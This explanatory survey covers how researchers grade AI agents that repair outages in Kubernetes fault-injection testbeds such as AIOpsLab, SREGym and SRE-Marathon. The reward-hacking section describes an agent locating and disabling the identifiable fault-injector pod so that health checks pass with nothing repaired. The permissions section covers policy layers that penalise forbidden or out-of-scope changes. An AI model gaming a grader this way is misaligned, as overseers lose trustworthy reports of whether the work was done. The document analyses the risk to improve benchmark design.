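# Grading site-reliability agents on production outage fixes in fault-injection testbeds

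## What these testbeds are and what they measure

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running, which includes monitoring them and fixing them when they break. A site-reliability agent is an AI agent that diagnoses and repairs these failures. Researchers measure how well an agent does this in a fault-injection testbed, which runs a small live copy of a cloud service with simulated users. They break something in the service on purpose, let the agent work on the problem, and check whether the service is healthy afterwards.

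Engineers have an established practice, called chaos engineering, of deliberately breaking their own systems to learn whether they withstand faults such as a lost machine or a slow network. Agent testbeds borrow this technique, but as *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) explains, they score the agent's response to the fault rather than the system's resilience.

Grading is difficult because a service can become healthy again while the fault that broke it remains. Many design choices in these testbeds concern how much restored health counts as evidence of a repair.

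### One outage from start to finish

*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a testbed from Microsoft and three universities, uses the example of a wrong port number on a social networking site to explain its design. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later university testbed, has its own version of the example.

The site, Social Network, consists of 28 microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and call one another over the network. One handles user accounts, another the text of posts, and another their storage. Kubernetes, the standard system for running microservices, runs each of them in one or more pods. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts, stops and replaces. A deployment specifies which program a group of pods should run and how many copies of it. If a pod crashes, Kubernetes starts another to match the deployment. Because pods are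 often replaced, other programs reach them through a fixed name, and Kubernetes forwards the traffic to a port (a numbered connection point) on a running pod.

In this outage, the injector, the program that puts the fault into the system, changes that port number for the user-service microservice. The pod keeps running normally, but its traffic now arrives at a port where nothing is listening. When someone tries to publish a post, the program that assembles posts calls user-service and gets a "Connection refused" error, as in a sample log from Microsoft's *AIOpsLab* announcement.

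Clark and colleagues follow an older convention in computer engineering that separates fault, error and failure. The wrong port number is the fault, the refused connection is the error, and the post that never appears is the failure. An error does not always lead to a failure. If the calling program had a fallback for a refused connection, the fault might remain without users ever seeing anything wrong.

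Engineers and agents read the state of the system from its telemetry, which comes in three main forms. Metrics are numbers over time, such as requests per second or memory in use. Logs are the lines of text that programs write as they work. Traces follow a single request from one microservice to the next. Alerts are messages that go out automatically when the telemetry meets a rule. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the testbeds, uses 44 such rules. One of them fires when the share of requests at the site's entry point that end in server errors stays above 10% for a full minute.

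That rule alerts on the failure rather than the underlying fault, which is good practice. *Incident Management Guide*, a primer from Google by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises alerting on symptoms that users experience, because measurements of a system's internals don't reliably indicate harm to users. But when such an alert clears, it shows only that the symptom has stopped.

Chen and colleagues divide the response to an outage into four tasks:

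- **Detection.** The agent says whether anything is wrong at all, yes or no.
- **Localization.** It names the place where the fault sits. Here the right answer is user-service, although the complaints turn up in the logs of its healthy neighbour.
- **Root-cause analysis.** It identifies the layer of the system and the type of fault. For the port, this is a misconfiguration in the layer that Kubernetes manages.
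- **Mitigation.** It changes the live system until the service works, for instance by setting the port number back.

In AIOpsLab each of these is a separate problem with its own score. Clark and colleagues object that real incidents are not divided this way, because what an engineer finds or tries early on shapes every later decision. Their agents get one incident and submit first a diagnosis in plain language, then a completed repair.

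### Restoring service before finding the cause

Mitigation covers any action that ends the harm to users, whether or not it removes the fault. Engineers often deliberately mitigate first and investigate later. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, recommends making the system work as well as it can before looking for the root cause of a major outage. That may mean sending traffic to a part of the system that still works, refusing some traffic, or switching off features to lighten the load. Users gain nothing if the system dies during the investigation. The chapter also recommends saving logs and other evidence along the way for the later search for the cause.

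Google measures mean time to mitigation, which ends when the harm stops, separately from mean time to repair, which ends when the full fix is in (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*). Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a short standard list of mitigations that an engineer can try before knowing the cause: drain traffic, roll back to an earlier version, restart, or add capacity. In the simulated outage they walk through, the AI tool proposes a restart and the engineer approves it, but the restart fails. The cause is an error in a recent configuration change, and the service recovers only after the engineer reverts that change.

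An outage at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, shows how much mitigation can differ from repair. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a configuration file. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the first errors reached customers at 11:28 and an automated test detected them at 11:31. Engineers at first suspected an attack. At 13:05, before they had settled on a cause, they moved two affected services to an older version of the routing software, which had the same defect but did less damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:30 they sent out an earlier copy of the file, which ended most of the harm but did not, by itself, change the database query that had written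 the bad one.

Early in that outage, the network also kept recovering on its own. Cloudflare's systems regenerated the file every five minutes, and only part of the database had received the permissions change, so each new file could be good or bad. A health check during one of the good intervals would have passed even though the defect remained.

### Why grading a repair differs from running unit tests

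Graders of coding agents can use unit tests, small programs that call a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. The code usually doesn't change while the tests run, and running them again should give the same result, but little of this applies to a live service.

A fault can have many correct fixes. If traffic is being sent to the wrong port, an agent could correct the port number, roll back the configuration, or make the program listen on the port where traffic now arrives. Any of these can restore service, so a grader who compared the agent's commands with a model answer would fail good repairs. Chen and colleagues instead check the state of the whole system, for example whether all the services are running. They check more than the part they broke because an agent may damage something else while fixing it.

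The system also keeps changing while the agent works and while the grader checks it. For example, Kubernetes replaces crashed pods without the agent's help. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for root-cause analysis, verified every fault after injecting it because Kubernetes's recovery mechanisms may mask the fault. It discarded any case that still failed validation after three attempts at correction.

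In a metastable failure, by contrast, an overload sustains itself after the event that triggered it has passed. To produce one in a hotel booking application, Clark and colleagues set connections to time out after 50 milliseconds, allow 30 retries, and send 3,000 requests per second. A brief shortage of processing power then makes requests time out together, and the retries keep the application too busy to recover. Cloudflare had a milder version of this problem. After it restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts, increased by retries, overwhelmed the customer dashboard until about 15:30. A grader who takes a single reading just after the repair may catch such a system while it is still recovering or getting worse.

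Even the agent's behaviour varies with the state of the system. Using IBM's testbed, *ITBench*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran every outage scenario ten times with each model, and the same agent solved a given scenario on some runs and failed it on others. They attribute this to small differences in live telemetry, which are enough to change the text a language model produces.

Clark and colleagues note that the outcome of a repair plan is observable only at run time. Faults can also stay hidden until then. The code faults that Tian and colleagues inject through software updates all pass the unit tests of the service they break. One is a new price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects valid prices below one dollar, such as 99 cents.

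So the grader has to be a program that examines the running service, called a mitigation check here and a mitigation oracle in most papers. These checks differ considerably in what they examine. Jha and colleagues count an outage as mitigated when the alert has cleared, while Clark and colleagues require that the fault itself is resolved and the system is healthy again. A check can give a false pass, meaning that it accepts a response although the fault remains or the fix would not hold in production.

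### A pass as a score and as a reward

One complete run is an episode: a healthy system, one injected scenario, the agent's attempt, and a score. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the average over many episodes estimates the agent's chance of success. Jha and colleagues define success in these terms. Slightly simplified, the quantity is

E over scenarios p of [ I(final state = goal state) ]

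where E is the average over scenarios drawn from some distribution, and I equals 1 if the agent leaves the system in the goal state and 0 if it does not. Papers often report the result as pass@1, the success rate when the agent gets a single attempt.

A benchmark uses the mitigation check to estimate this number for a finished agent. Reinforcement learning can use the same check, unchanged, to try to raise the number. The agent attempts many episodes, and the training procedure adjusts the underlying model so that actions that led to a 1 become more likely. Microsoft suggests using AIOpsLab as a training environment, or "gym". Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable pairings of a fault with a system component, and propose that each could become a training episode. Tian and colleagues argue that their metrics suit training because a program computes them from recorded evidence, with no language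 model acting as judge.

Using a check this way risks reward hacking, where an agent earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. Clark and colleagues point out that in AIOpsLab and ITBench the injector runs as an identifiable pod, which an agent could find and disable. If the fault lasts only as long as the injector runs, disabling it ends the outage, and the check may well pass even though the agent has repaired nothing. Such a pass inflates a benchmark score, but it does more damage in training, because each reward makes the agent more likely to take the shortcut again.

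### Four testbeds

| Testbed | Built by | Date | Applications | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Microsoft, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), UC Berkeley, Indian Institute of Science | January 2025 | Social Network, Hotel Reservation | 48 problems |
| ITBench (SRE part) | IBM, UIUC | February 2025 | Astronomy Shop | 42 scenarios |
| SREGym | UIUC, University of Toronto, Arizona State University | May 2026 | Social Network, Hotel Reservation, Train Ticket, Astronomy Shop, two in-house applications | 90 problems |
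| SRE-Marathon | University of Toronto, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | September 2026 | Astronomy Shop, Online Boutique, Train Ticket | 700 faults in the catalogue, about 60 per run |

Most of the applications are open demonstration systems, and their names show what they imitate. Train Ticket is the largest in SRE-Marathon, with 41 services, compared with 20 for Astronomy Shop and 11 for Online Boutique.

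SRE scenarios, the only ones that deal with outages, make up less than half of ITBench. The first release had 94 scenarios, of which 42 concern SRE, 50 concern security compliance and two concern cloud costs. The agent gets request traces in half of the SRE scenarios. Jha, Arora and colleagues later reported 102 scenarios across all three areas in the conference version of *ITBench* (July 2025), while Clark and colleagues (2026) put the SRE part at 36. Most of the scenarios were never public, since the builders hold them back for testing agents that others submit. The code repository for IBM's *ITBench* (2025) offers six SRE scenarios and 21 fault mechanisms as open source.

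The problem counts in the table are not directly comparable. AIOpsLab counts each task as a separate problem, so the wrong-port fault alone accounts for 12 of its 48 problems, with four tasks for each of three target services. Going by the list of faults, only 11 of the 48 require the agent to repair anything. Each of SREGym's 90 problems is a whole incident, but 34 of them are ported from AIOpsLab and ITBench. SREGym can also add noise in the form of harmless, temporary disturbances alongside the real fault. SRE-Marathon departs furthest from the pattern of one fault per episode, with overlapping faults that arrive over an hour. Every two minutes, the agent receives the accumulated alerts but no description of any incident.

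The four projects are also not independent of one another. Yinfang Chen, AIOpsLab's first author, also co-wrote ITBench and SREGym. Jackson Clark worked on ITBench before leading SREGym, and Yifang Tian worked on SREGym before leading SRE-Marathon. The later papers often criticise the earlier testbeds, and that criticism comes partly from people who helped build them.

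## Building the system and injecting the fault

In each episode, the testbed deploys the application, sends it traffic, confirms that it is healthy, injects the fault, and confirms that the intended failure appears. The agent should start only after the second confirmation. Without these confirmations, an agent could repair the injected fault and still fail the grading check because the service was already unhealthy, or pass by doing nothing because the fault never took effect.

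### From a working site to a refused connection

Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes, installs these applications from configuration files, so each episode can begin from the same state. The testbeds can run on modest hardware. Clark and colleagues can set up SREGym with Astronomy Shop in under five minutes on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. They use Kind, a program that emulates a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that Kubernetes manages) on one computer. Tian and colleagues run their main experiments on a single virtual machine, also with 32 GB of memory. They divide it into two simulated sites and add a 25-millisecond network delay each way, which is typical of two sites on the same continent.

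A traffic generator simulates user requests. Without them, many faults would cause no visible failure. For example, a wrong port number does no harm until a program tries to connect.

Chen and colleagues write each AIOpsLab problem as

P = ⟨T, C, S⟩, with C = ⟨E, I⟩

T is the task, such as localization or mitigation, and S is the expected solution. C is the context, which consists of E and I. E is the environment, which includes the application, the fault and the traffic. The testbed hides E from the agent. I is the information the agent receives, including a description of the service and the task, instructions for its tools, and any telemetry it requests.

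The localization problem for the wrong port on Social Network takes about twenty lines of code. The definition names the application and gives "user-service" as the right answer. One function then sends the site 100 requests a second for ten seconds. Another calls the injector with user-service as the target and a Kubernetes misconfiguration as the fault. A final function compares the agent's answer with "user-service" and records how long the agent took. By changing the target, a tester can inject the same fault into ten of the site's services. The errors spread differently in each case because each service has different neighbours.

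*Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds* (Shetty, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier description of the prototype, gives the port numbers. For each service, Kubernetes stores the port that callers use and the target port on the pod, where it forwards the traffic. Both should be 9090, but the injector changes the target port to 9999. When compose-post-service, the program that assembles posts, calls port 9090, Kubernetes forwards the call to port 9999. The user's post never appears, and the log shows "Connection refused" for user-service, port 9090.

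The port number in that log line is correct. The wrong number, 9999, appears only in the configuration of user-service, whose pod is running normally and has not restarted. To find the fault, an agent has to go from one service's log to another service's configuration.

Shetty and colleagues gave this problem to an agent built on GPT-4. It detected the fault in 14 seconds and took another 36 to repair it. The agent mistyped a name on its first try at the repair, and on its second try it set 9999 back to 9090 with a single command.

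Shetty and colleagues see a further advantage in breaking a live system. A model can't have seen the failure's logs and metrics in training, because they don't exist until the episode runs. But AIOpsLab is open source, so a later model may well have read the problem definitions with their answers.

### Defects and symptoms

The wrong port is a stored value that stays wrong until somebody changes it, which makes it suitable for testing repair. Chen and colleagues call this a functional fault, one whose underlying cause an agent can diagnose and correct. Most faults in AIOpsLab's library are functional, including missing database credentials, a deleted database user, a deployment scaled down to zero pods, a pod assigned to a machine that doesn't exist, and a buggy image (the packaged program from which a pod starts).

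Another example is revoking database rights. Geo, a service in the hotel booking site, has its own database, and the injector takes away the administrator's rights on it. The database keeps running, but Geo logs errors when it tries to use it. An agent can end the failure by granting the rights again. AIOpsLab pairs each injection function with a recovery function, so the testbed can also undo the fault.

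Symptomatic faults produce a visible symptom with no deeper cause. AIOpsLab has two, a failed pod and lost network packets, and injects both with Chaos Mesh, an open-source chaos engineering tool. Chen and colleagues use these faults in four of the 48 problems, and only to test detection and localization, because there is no root cause for an agent to explain or repair.

Clark and colleagues' rule for building benchmarks is to inject defects rather than symptoms. When a chaos tool drops packets, the service itself has no defect or bad setting to correct, so the only fix is to stop the tool, which an engineer with a real network fault could not do. By their count, 6 of 36 SRE scenarios in ITBench use a Chaos Mesh schedule. MicroRemed, a benchmark for automated repair of microservices, takes all of its faults from Chaos Mesh.

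These are the faults that an agent can end by disabling the injector. The objection matters much less when a benchmark grades only the diagnosis. Clark and colleagues also criticise *Cloud-OpsBench* for using a chaos tool, but its agents never repair anything. It uses the tool for processor load, network delay and packet loss, and the category covering those faults contains 76 of its 754 cases. Most of the others are produced by Kubernetes commands and altered program code.

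SREGym doesn't keep entirely to its own rule either. Its injectors kill processes, overload hardware, and make system calls fail using eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the Linux kernel. For one problem, Clark and colleagues mark parts of a simulated disk as unreadable, which crashes the databases on it. No command can repair that disk, but an engineer couldn't repair a real one with a command either, and would probably move the database elsewhere. A better test of an injected fault may be whether the fix that works in production also works in the testbed. The wrong port passes easily, and a bad disk passes if the agent can move the data off it, but packet loss that continues wherever the service is moved fails the test.

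Clark and colleagues also want the faults to look like mistakes people make. In one problem, they add an extra "r" to the end of an image name. Kubernetes can't find an image with that name, so the pod never starts. A random string would have the same effect, but it would look planted. They avoid running a chaos pod in the cluster because an agent could easily spot it. Even a realistic fault can be a weak test of repair if it disappears when a pod restarts.

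### Confirming that the fault took hold

Kubernetes is built to recover from failures, so an injected fault may not cause the intended outage. For example, an injector might try to leave a new pod with nowhere to run by "tainting" a machine, which means marking it so that Kubernetes won't place ordinary pods there. If another machine has room, Kubernetes starts the pod there and nothing fails. An agent that correctly reported no outage would then get a zero.

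*Cloud-OpsBench* guards against this with three AI agents that prepare each case:

- **The Generator** writes a plan. It lists the state that the system must be in beforehand, the injection commands, and the conditions that should hold afterwards.
- **The Executor** restores a clean deployment and confirms that it is healthy. If the fault concerns a user-facing service, this includes a complete user request. It then injects the fault.
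- **The Verifier** checks that the fault is active at its target and that the expected local failure has appeared. If the plan predicts effects elsewhere in the application, it looks for those too.

When a check fails, the Verifier reports what went wrong, and the Generator can choose another target or a stronger disturbance. It can't change the type of fault or the criteria for success, so it can't get a case accepted by lowering the standard. The cycle then restarts from a clean deployment, with at most three corrections. Of the 800 plans the process produced, 46 never led to a stable failure that an agent could diagnose.

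*Cloud-OpsBench* then saves the state of the broken system and shows every agent the same evidence, so one successful verification is enough. A live testbed has to inject the fault again for each agent, and the same fault can be milder or more widespread depending on what the system is doing then.

Tian and colleagues admit a fault to the SRE-Marathon catalogue only if it reproduces the intended failure and the system recovers once they remove it. For code and configuration changes they compare five minutes before the change with five minutes after it. A specific log message must be absent before and present after, while the application as a whole keeps serving requests. The fault must also cause at least one of the following:

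- an average of four or more server errors a minute
- at least ten new error messages a minute in the logs
- a restart of a service instance

They also confirm that the faulty version is the one running, because an error alone doesn't prove it. For a code change, they look for text from the patch in the new image and check that no earlier image contains it. For a configuration change, they restore the setting, repeat the whole test, and count only the second result as evidence. They consider the system recovered only when the original version is back, the service processes requests, and the error message has stopped.

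A repair score depends on the recovery test. If the system stayed broken after the fault was removed, even a perfect repair would fail the check. Tian and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the procedure, because they validate each fault alone and for only five minutes. In a full run, a fault may be masked by others or appear only later.

Some benchmarks keep the fault injector's record as evidence. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) includes the Chaos Mesh status for each of its 302 incidents and an audit trail of why some attempts to collect an incident were rejected. The status shows that the tool ran, which is weaker evidence than a failed request. The benchmark also stores logs and metrics, which can show whether the service was affected.

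### Noise and simultaneous faults

When a system has one fault and is otherwise quiet, anything unusual probably points to that fault. Production systems are rarely that quiet, so SREGym can add noise by pausing or restarting unrelated pods, delaying or dropping packets, and using up resources on a machine. These are much the same disturbances that Clark and colleagues reject as faults, but they work well as noise because they pass without repair.

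Clark and colleagues started two randomly chosen disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. The framework adds this noise separately from the problem definition, so the same problem can run with and without it. Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 2 to 11 percentage points for every combination of agent and model. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they found, which was sometimes the noise.

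When a problem contains several real faults, the agent also has to decide which to deal with first. In one SREGym problem on Social Network, a wrong port breaks a service that user requests depend on, while a scheduling error keeps a monitoring pod from starting. Users notice only the port fault, so the agent should deal with that first. In other problems, a single cause makes several components fail together, and the agent has to recognise that the symptoms belong to one fault.

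SRE-Marathon goes much further. It injects new faults over an hour, about four times as often at the end as at the beginning. On average about six faults are active at once, and the peak is 10 or 11. Because services depend on one another, between 39% and 76% of alerts fit several active faults, depending on the application. Tian and colleagues say that they chose this load to stress agents and that it doesn't represent a typical hour in production.

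The testbed removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, even if the agent has done nothing. The service can therefore recover without a repair, and Tian and colleagues give no credit for recovery that results from this cleanup.

### Building a metastable failure

A metastable failure needs several events in the right order. In the hotel booking example, Clark and colleagues first set the short timeout and the 30 retries. They then raise the traffic to 3,000 requests a second, which the application can only just handle. Finally, they briefly stress the processors.

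With 30 retries, one call can become 31 attempts, so 3,000 calls a second can become up to 93,000 attempts a second. A small fraction of that maximum is enough to keep the overload going after the stress ends.

This is almost the opposite of the problem with chaos tools. Stopping the injector doesn't help here because the stress that triggered the failure has already ended, so the agent has to change the conditions that keep the overload going.

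Other metastable problems in SREGym pair a bad setting with a tight limit on processing power or memory. In one, the bad setting makes every program clear out unused memory far too often, in a part of the cluster with little capacity. The limit causes no error messages of its own, and an agent will find it only by reading the deployment's configuration. The problem is designed to require the agent to correct the setting, lift the limit, and restart the application so that it begins without the backlog. None of the agents that Clark and colleagues tested identified both causes.

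Some failures need much finer timing, down to a particular moment within one request. *SequenceFI* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service that charges a customer but whose reply is then lost. The checkout service's request times out, and it may charge the customer again. An injector that blocks the payment request before the charge can't reproduce this, because the first charge never happens. Injectors need similar control to reproduce a rejection that arrives just after the caller has reported success, or a fault that affects only some of several identical calls.

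Tan and colleagues place a small program beside each service to watch its messages and trigger the fault once the chosen events have happened. In 450 valid trials across nine scenarios, it always acted at the right moment. They built it to test services rather than agents, but the payment example also matters for grading repairs. After a double charge, a service can pass a health test, with every pod healthy and the next request succeeding, while the customer is still missing money.

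### Faults that arrive as software updates

Many outages begin with engineers' own changes. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues reproduce this by releasing faulty updates through the same build process that the agent can use for repairs. AIOpsLab has a buggy image and SREGym also injects buggy code, so Tian and colleagues overstate slightly when they argue that existing benchmarks typically rely on chaos tools and leave such failures out. SRE-Marathon adds the release of the faulty update, so the agent can return to the previous version or write and release a correction.

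Of the 700 faults in the catalogue, 263 are code or configuration changes that Tian and colleagues wrote by hand. A code fault is a plausible new feature or cleanup of existing code with a wrong assumption hidden in it. For example, a new currency lookup leaves out a currency that the shop supports, so customers who use that currency get an incorrect default value. In another, new code limits the length of shopping-cart identifiers, so the cart rejects some that it used to accept.

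Each code change passes the unit tests and the service's lint checks, which scan source code for common mistakes. Ordinary requests must be able to trigger the bug, so Tian and colleagues reject any change that fails only on an input made up for the benchmark.

To decide how often each type of fault occurs, they use a study of severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, which Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues published in 2022 as *How to Fight Production Incidents?* The testbed draws a cause according to these shares and then picks a matching fault:

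| Cause | Share | Example from SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 27.0% | New code omits a supported currency |
| Dependency | 16.4% | A service that others rely on becomes slow or unreachable |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% | The processor has no capacity left |
| Deployment | 13.2% | The image has a wrong version label |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% | Code reads a setting under a new name, but the deployment still uses the old one |
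| Database or network | 10.5% | A network name stops resolving to an address |
| Authentication | 4.6% | A shared password stops working |

When an application doesn't support every cause, the shares of the remaining causes grow in proportion. Online Boutique and Train Ticket have no database or network faults in the catalogue, so their share of code bugs rises to about 30%. The figures describe a single Microsoft product, and another company's outages could look quite different. Even so, the figures are a better guide than the catalogue's own proportions, which partly depend on what faults were practical to build.

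### Episodes with nothing wrong

An agent on call also has to recognise when a system is fine. AIOpsLab includes two detection problems with no fault, one for each application. The traffic runs as usual, and the agent should answer "no" when asked whether anything is wrong.

In early 2025, Chen and colleagues gave four agents two problems with no injected fault, and only GPT-4-turbo with a plain command line answered correctly. The other three mistook normal activity, such as the simulated traffic, for a fault. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, and two problems are too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

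The result changes how to interpret their other detection scores. An agent called Flash scored 100% on detection, yet it was one of the three that reported faults in a healthy system. The published percentages fit a total of 13 detection problems, the number that contain a fault. An agent that always answered "yes" would also score 100% on those 13. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which an agent correctly answered "yes" but based its answer on normal traffic unrelated to the injected fault.

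SRE-Marathon injects faults for an hour in each run, then injects no new ones for 30 minutes. The agent gets no notice of this change. It still has the full history of alerts, and it has to work out for itself that there is less and less left to repair.

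## Letting the agent in: tools, permissions and time limits

Once the fault takes effect, the agent needs a way to read and change the system's state. Its permissions and step limit restrict what graders can conclude from a pass or a fail. Without permission to change anything, the agent can't show that it can make repairs, and if it runs out of steps before its first repair, it fails for a reason that may have little to do with its skill.

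### A fixed interface or open tools

In AIOpsLab, a program called the orchestrator stands between the agent and the cloud. The agent's developer supplies one function, which takes a text description of the service's state and returns the agent's next action. The orchestrator calls this function, carries out the action with its own privileged access, and returns the output or error message to the agent. It repeats this until the agent submits an answer or reaches the step limit. By default the agent can fetch logs, metrics and traces, or run shell commands that pass a security filter.

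Chen and colleagues built this layer because existing cloud tools work better for people than for language models. Irrelevant output that an engineer can ignore may distract an agent. The orchestrator also gives every agent the same documentation and logs each action with the resulting state, which makes runs easier to compare.

The drawback is that the score partly measures how well a model uses the interface. GPT-3.5 often wrote a call in the wrong format, apologised, and repeated the mistake, up to 14 times in a 20-step run. The trace tool saves its data to disk and returns only the location, but agents sometimes printed the raw data in full, which could overwhelm the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).

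SREGym makes no assumptions about how an agent works. It runs five tool servers, one each for metrics, logs, traces, cluster commands and submissions. They use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. The agent can use the servers in any order, and developers who prefer their own tools can connect directly to the monitoring systems. The agent only has to call "submit", once for its diagnosis and once for its repair, and it never learns whether the diagnosis was right.

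Clark and colleagues object that AIOpsLab's orchestrator requires ReAct, a design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, so developers have to port any agent that works differently. Chen and colleagues needed only 41 to 60 lines of code to port each of their agents. But coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already run their own loop with their own tools, and making them hand over one action at a time could change how they perform. SREGym can test both, alongside Stratus, a specialised repair agent.

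With an open interface, however, the results also depend on each agent's tools. Stratus has custom tools for metrics, traces and service dependencies, and 15–17% of its tool calls use them. Claude Code and Codex had to find the monitoring addresses and write raw web requests, which made up only 2–3% of their calls. With the same model, Claude Code used 1.81 times as many tokens as Stratus, which filters telemetry before the model reads it. These differences are useful in a score for choosing products, but not in one for comparing models.

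### What the agent may change

Repair requires write access, which also lets an agent make the outage worse. SRE-Marathon uses the same protocol as SREGym but offers a fixed set of 19 tools, which Tian and colleagues sort into tiers:

- **Read (10 tools).** These show alerts, metrics, logs, traces, cluster state and source code.
- **Report (1 tool).** The agent uses it to group alerts into incidents, name a cause for each, and state whether the incident is over.
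- **Act (1 tool).** It restarts the pods of a deployment.
- **Guarded (7 tools).** These roll back or scale a deployment, change settings, and build and release code patches. Each call must cite an incident that the agent has already reported.

A policy layer checks every change before it reaches the cluster. It identifies which resources the change would affect, restricts the agent to the benchmark's own resources, and limits the number of changes per call to the agent. The agent may not read secrets such as passwords, delete a namespace (the section of the cluster that holds an application), or edit the benchmark's rules. A single attempt to do any of these halves the score for the whole run, even if the policy layer blocks it. None of the ten methods in the published results tried any of them.

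The testbed records every tool call, and from the record Tian and colleagues compute how often an agent oversteps:

Risk = (out-of-scope changes + forbidden attempts) / (all changes made + forbidden attempts)

A change is out of scope if it touches services the cited incident doesn't affect. An agent that makes ten changes, two of them out of scope, and one forbidden attempt has a risk of 3/11, or 0.27.

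The record is complete only if the agent has no other way to access the system. Tian and colleagues therefore turn off Codex's shell and web search and confine Claude Code's file tools to its own notes folder. They describe both products as unmodified, but an engineer would normally use them with fewer restrictions.

Restrictions can also be part of the agent. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by AIOpsLab's first author, describes Stratus, a system of several cooperating agents. Those that detect and diagnose faults can only read, and only one agent at a time can write. A filter blocks namespace deletion, chained shell commands and interactive sessions. Interactive sessions are a problem because the agent can't type into them. If it opens a database prompt inside a pod, for example, the command hangs until it times out. With GPT-4o, 10.5% of Stratus's commands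 would have hung without the filter.

Stratus also undoes repairs that make matters worse. Before each attempt it records the state s of the system, whose severity is

μ(s) = w₁·(alerts) + w₂·(service-level violations) + w₃·(unhealthy nodes)

with positive weights. If μ is higher after the attempt, Stratus restores the recorded state and can try another plan, up to nine times. Each attempt may contain at most 20 commands. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo isn't always possible, for instance when a change has affected an application's own data or an outside system.

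### Live systems and recorded ones

A live system responds to what the agent does, so a grader can see whether a repair worked. But because the same injected fault varies from run to run, part of the difference between two agents' results may come from the outage rather than the agents, as *Cloud-OpsBench* points out. Repeated runs can average out this variation, but they cost more.

*Cloud-OpsBench* uses recorded tool responses instead. Once a fault is confirmed, a program runs twelve diagnostic tools against the broken system, with all the arguments that are valid for that case, and stores the responses. An average Train Ticket case has 1,708 responses and takes up less than 9 MiB. An agent that later asks for a service's logs gets the stored response. The agent still decides what to look at, but a query outside the stored set returns an error or nothing.

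Clark and colleagues argue against snapshots because noise and changing conditions are part of the job, and because engineers learn from how a system responds to their probes. A more basic limit is that a snapshot can't show whether a repair works. An agent investigating the wrong-port fault could find 9999 in a recorded configuration, but it couldn't change it to 9090 and see whether posts appear again. *Cloud-OpsBench* explicitly leaves live repair out of its scope.

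ITBench-AA also grades only diagnosis, unlike IBM's ITBench, which includes repair tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, launched ITBench-AA with IBM in May 2026. The agent works on saved files, although the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), describes models diagnosing "live systems". Each of the 59 tasks contains the alerts, events, traces, metrics, logs and service map of one incident. The agent searches these with shell commands and submits a list of the Kubernetes objects it holds responsible. Every model runs in the same agent program, has up to 100 turns, and attempts each task three times.

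The score for one attempt is

- 0, if the list misses any true root cause
- TP / (TP + FP) otherwise

where TP is the number of true root causes on the list and FP is the number of wrong entries. In one public task, a network policy blocks the shop's frontend. An agent that names only the policy scores 1. If it names the frontend as well, it scores 0.5, and if it names only the frontend, it scores 0. Naming the tool that injected the fault also costs points. A joint version of the announcement, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), gives the example of a Chaos Mesh controller, which counts as a wrong entry.

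The results page, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol in first place with 56.2%. The score measures diagnosis only, because the model had no chance to repair any outages. Wrong entries lower the score, so it isn't quite the share of outages that the model diagnosed. A model would score 50% if it found every cause but always added an equal number of wrong entries, or if it answered half of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest.

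### One incident or continuous duty

Except in AIOpsLab's detection problems, the agents in these benchmarks start work knowing that something is wrong. Each episode also has only one incident, so a grader can tell fairly easily which fault a repair was meant for. An engineer on call may have to detect the problem first, and may face several incidents at once.

SRE-Marathon calls the agent every 120 seconds and lets each call run for at most 110 seconds. The agent gets no notice when a fault begins. Each call starts a new process, which receives all alerts so far and a private workspace that persists between calls. Tian and colleagues chose a fixed interval, rather than a call for each alert, so that every agent gets the same number of chances to act however many alerts fire. A nominal 90-minute run has about 45 calls. Since a fault lasts four to twelve minutes, the agent has only about two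 to six calls to notice, diagnose and repair it.

Agents use the workspace differently. Codex resumes one long conversation at every call, while Claude Code starts a new one each time and relies on notes it has written to itself. Tian and colleagues' own ReAct agent carries over only the incidents it has opened. The scorer grades the diagnosis only on what the agent has filed through the report tool and ignores private notes.

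Two runs with the same type of fault, a wrong image label, show how little time an agent has. On Online Boutique, Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault appeared. The service recovered within another five minutes, two minutes before the scheduled cleanup. On Astronomy Shop, Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It then chose the correct rollback, but the cleanup came two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect. A testbed that left the fault in place would probably have passed this run.

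### Step and time limits

| Benchmark | System | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Live | Steps, set by the tester |
| Cloud-OpsBench | Recorded | 20 steps in the main experiments |
| ITBench-AA | Recorded | 100 turns |
| SREGym | Live | 1,800 seconds |
| SRE-Marathon | Live | 110 seconds per call |

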